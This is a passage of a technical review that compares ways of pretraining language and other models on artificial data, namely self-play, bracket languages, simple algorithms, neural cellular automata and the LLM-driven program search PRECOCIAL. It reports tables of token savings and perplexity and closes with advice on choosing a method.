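Stopping self-play earlier might help more. If a checkpoint from after 1 billion bytes gave the same head start, six runs would save as much training as the learner needed. The last checkpoint may not be the best one. Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, trained a 44-million-weight network on five kinds of artificial data and then on predicting a chemical property of molecules. With four of the five, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of artificial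 training and then declined. After the largest amounts, the network often did worse than one that started from random weights.

The exception was the only artificial task the network never learned to solve, which suggests that too much practice on a mastered task makes a network over-specialised. A generator that keeps changing its programs might avoid this. Starting natural-data training from several saved stages of one self-play run would show whether it does, and would take little compute.

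### Brackets, simple algorithms and automata

Other researchers prepare a model for real data by first training it on artificial data that needs no trained generator. One of the simplest kinds is a formal language of nested brackets, such as `([{}])`. To predict the next closing bracket, a network has to remember which brackets are open and in what order. Hu, Petty and colleagues used such languages in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). According to *PRECOCIAL* (Gu, Payani and Ellis, 2026), a model with 1 billion weights that began this way needed 33% fewer tokens to match the final error of one that didn't.

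Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, added the inputs and outputs of simple algorithms. One task removes duplicates, turning 1 2 2 into 1 2. Another merges two lists, turning 1 2 and 2 3 into 1 2 3, and a third sorts a list. The best task depended on what came next, but very little practice was enough:

| Natural data | Artificial tokens | Share of the natural data needed for the same error |
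|---|---|---|
| Web text, 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Code, 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Mathematics problems, 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, 2.1 million artificial tokens replaced about 295 million real ones. This saved data as well as computing, because the researchers gave the model less text rather than fewer repeats of the same text. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, 82 million artificial tokens replaced 2.1 billion tokens of web text or 2.5 billion of code.

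On small test tasks, the benefit disappeared when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each artificial sequence, and largely disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The benefit therefore comes from what the network has learned about order, not merely from the sizes of its weights.

These training runs were short by current standards. The largest model was trained on 6.6 billion tokens of web text, about five per weight, while the usual rule of thumb for making the best use of computing power is about 20. The results don't show whether the lead would last through a full training run.

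Lee, Han and colleagues tested that more thoroughly in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026). Their data came from a grid of 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A tiny neural network with random weights calculated each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each training sequence used a new network, so the model could predict the later grids only by inferring the rule from the earlier ones. The researchers discarded any sequence that gzip could compress to less than half its size, which removed the most repetitive patterns.

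They trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of this data before ordinary pretraining. Their measure of the speed-up includes the artificial tokens in the cost:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{random start}}}{T_{\text{artificial}} + T_{\text{natural}}}$$

Each *T* is a number of tokens. The numerator is the number a model starting from random weights needs to reach its final error, and the denominator is the number a model starting from trained weights needs to reach the same error. For the largest model, trained on educational web pages, *S* was 1.6. If that figure applies to the whole run of 98 billion tokens, the model reached that error after about 61 billion, saving 37 billion. Each artificial token then saved more than 220 real ones, while self-play used about 200 artificial bytes for each real byte it saved. The difference is partly due to scale, since a run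 of 500 million bytes can't save billions. But the automata are also easy to make, as an ordinary processor can generate the whole dataset within minutes.

Lee and colleagues also compared data from automata with data from nested brackets, using the same number of tokens of each. The table gives the perplexity of models with 1.6 billion weights after training on natural data. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average error in bits per token, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

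| Starting point | Web text | Mathematical web pages | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| Automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |

The improvement in perplexity on web text from 14.66 to 13.82 is only 0.085 bits per token, or about 0.02 bits per byte. It can still save a lot of training, because a large model's error falls so slowly late in training that reducing it by a few hundredths of a bit takes billions of tokens. The effect on practical tasks was modest. Given 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, the model solved 37.9% after training first on automata and 36.6% after starting from random weights.

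The largest model kept its lead throughout the 98 billion tokens. This is consistent with the narrowing gap in the self-play experiment, because the two experiments stopped at different points. Cowsik and colleagues trained small networks until they had almost stopped improving, when the limits of the network and the dataset matter more than where training began. The models trained on automata were still improving when their training ended, as most large language models are.

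The two groups got different results on web text about which trained layers to keep. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, mattered most, and that keeping the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did harm. Jiang and colleagues got the best results by keeping only the feed-forward layers. The best choice may therefore depend on the artificial data. Resetting one kind of layer in the self-play checkpoint would take little compute and might give a larger head start.

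### Searching for programs by their effect on natural data

In the methods above, people designed the artificial data, apart from self-play. Gu and colleagues instead had a language model write and revise a Python program that generates the data. Their method, PRECOCIAL, works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, writes a program that mixes rules for brackets, sorting, automata and similar patterns. The output may contain only abstract symbols, and a check rejects programs with common English words.
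2. A small network with 690,000 weights trains on the program's output for 15,000 updates.
3. A copy of the network trains on the natural dataset of interest for up to 10,000 updates. Its error on held-out data is the program's score.
4. Claude sees the score and a short sample of the natural data, and rewrites the program. The original network trains on the new output for 5,000 updates, and a new copy provides the next score.
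5. If the score is at least as good as the best so far, the researchers keep the new program and the updated network. Otherwise they go back to the previous versions of both.

A search tries ten programs, takes about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor and costs about $1.20 in Claude fees. Keeping one network throughout requires 60,000 updates on artificial data, instead of the 150,000 that ten new networks would need.

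To compare the programs fairly, the researchers trained new networks on each one for 60,000 updates before moving to natural data. The table shows how much lower the perplexity was than with two alternatives, averaged over two text and two code datasets. The hand-written program combines 28 rules from earlier research.

| Updates on natural data | Lead over random weights | Lead over the hand-written program |
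|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.69 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 20,000 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The trained network's lead over one that started from random weights shrank quickly and differed between datasets. On one of the two code datasets, the trained network was no better than the other after 10,000 updates.

This method also seems to use more computation than it saves once the artificial training is counted. A network with random weights typically needs about 12,000 updates on natural data to match the error that the pretrained network reaches after 10,000. Saving those 2,000 updates took 60,000 on artificial data, or 30 for each one saved, not counting the search. The amount of computation is trivial for networks this small, but the method makes sense mainly when natural data are scarce or when many models can reuse the program.

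Scoring programs by performance on natural data avoids the main weakness of the alignment reward, which can favour programs that teach the learner nothing useful outside self-play. Much of the benefit seems to come from the score itself. In one test, Gu and colleagues hid the target task, a puzzle about stacking blocks, so Claude saw only its own programs and their scores. None of the 298 rules it added involved planning, yet the resulting networks solved 19.6% of the puzzles, about the same as the 21.6% solved when Claude could see the task. The programs that the search chose for the block puzzle also worked as well on text and code as those it chose for text and code.

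Each score requires a training run, so PRECOCIAL tries only ten programs in a whole search. The alignment reward compares more than a thousand in every round and can adapt as the learner changes. PRECOCIAL's score also applies to only one dataset and one length of training, so the search may select programs that give a fast start over programs that help for longer.

Natural data also enter PRECOCIAL in several ways. The score depends on thousands of real documents, Claude sees samples of them, and Claude learned from human text. The scientific reason for self-play from random weights was to find out what a model can learn without natural data. Success with PRECOCIAL can't show this, though that doesn't matter to someone who only wants a better model.

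Epiplexity may help researchers choose between programs, since they can measure it on artificial data alone. Across 26 programs, Gu and colleagues found that higher epiplexity was associated with lower perplexity on Wikipedia text after further training, with a rank correlation of −0.64 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The network's final error on the artificial data was almost unrelated to its later performance. Epiplexity was less useful for choosing between similar programs from the same search.

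Cowsik and colleagues compared their checkpoint only with random weights, so the head start might not depend on self-play. Gu and colleagues trained a small network on randomly sampled programs in a language like Brainfuck, then on sliding-tile puzzles. It solved 15.4% of the puzzles, compared with 2.1% for a network that began with random weights and 23.7% for one that began with a PRECOCIAL program. Training on uniformly sampled programs does little to help a learner predict text, but it can evidently still provide a useful starting point. A fair test would also compare self-play with warm starts from uniform sampling and random grammars.

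### Choosing a method

| Starting material | Largest model tested | Natural data tested | Artificial training | Does the lead last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24 million weights | Text, photographs, sound | Probably 34 billion bytes | Narrows considerably by convergence |
| Simple algorithms | 1.3 billion | Text, code, mathematics | 2 to 82 million tokens | Yes, in runs of up to 10.5 billion tokens |
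| Neural cellular automata | 3 billion | Text, code, mathematics | 164 million tokens | Yes, through 98 billion tokens |
| PRECOCIAL | 3.4 million | Text, code, puzzles | 60,000 updates, plus the search | Shrinks quickly |

Automata are the best first choice for training a language model with a billion or more weights. The evidence for them comes from the largest models and the longest runs, and the published speed-up already accounts for the artificial tokens. Those tokens made up less than 0.2% of the longest run, so little is lost if they don't help. For code, brackets work almost as well and are easier to generate. Simple algorithms need so few tokens that a developer could test several on a small model before choosing one.

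For a specialised field with little data, PRECOCIAL is worth considering if it is practical to train models of the intended size many times. Head starts tend to matter most when data are scarce. In one test by Friedemann and colleagues, the benefit of training first on brackets grew steadily as they cut the number of training molecules from 108,446 to 1,000. But on their smallest dataset, with 642 molecules, four of the five kinds of artificial data gave a higher average error than using none.

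Of the four methods in the table, only self-play has results here for photographs and sound, where random grammars were a weak source of training data. Using an existing checkpoint requires nothing extra if the new model has the same design and also reads bytes. Running self-play just to get a starting point is hard to justify at present, especially for a language model that reads tokens. Such a model would need a new input layer, and nobody has tested whether the head start survives that change.

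The benefit may change with the size of the model, so a small trial can be misleading. With PRECOCIAL, the lead over random weights after 10,000 updates fell from 1.25 to 0.20 as the network grew from 150,000 to 3.4 million weights. With automata, the reduction in perplexity on educational web pages grew from 4% to 6% as the model went from 1.6 billion to 3 billion weights. On another collection of web text, however, the reduction fell from 8.6% at 400 million weights to 5.8% at 3 billion. A developer should run the trial at two or three sizes, give every model the same total budget, including the artificial data, and compare the errors at the end of training as well as the speed at the start.
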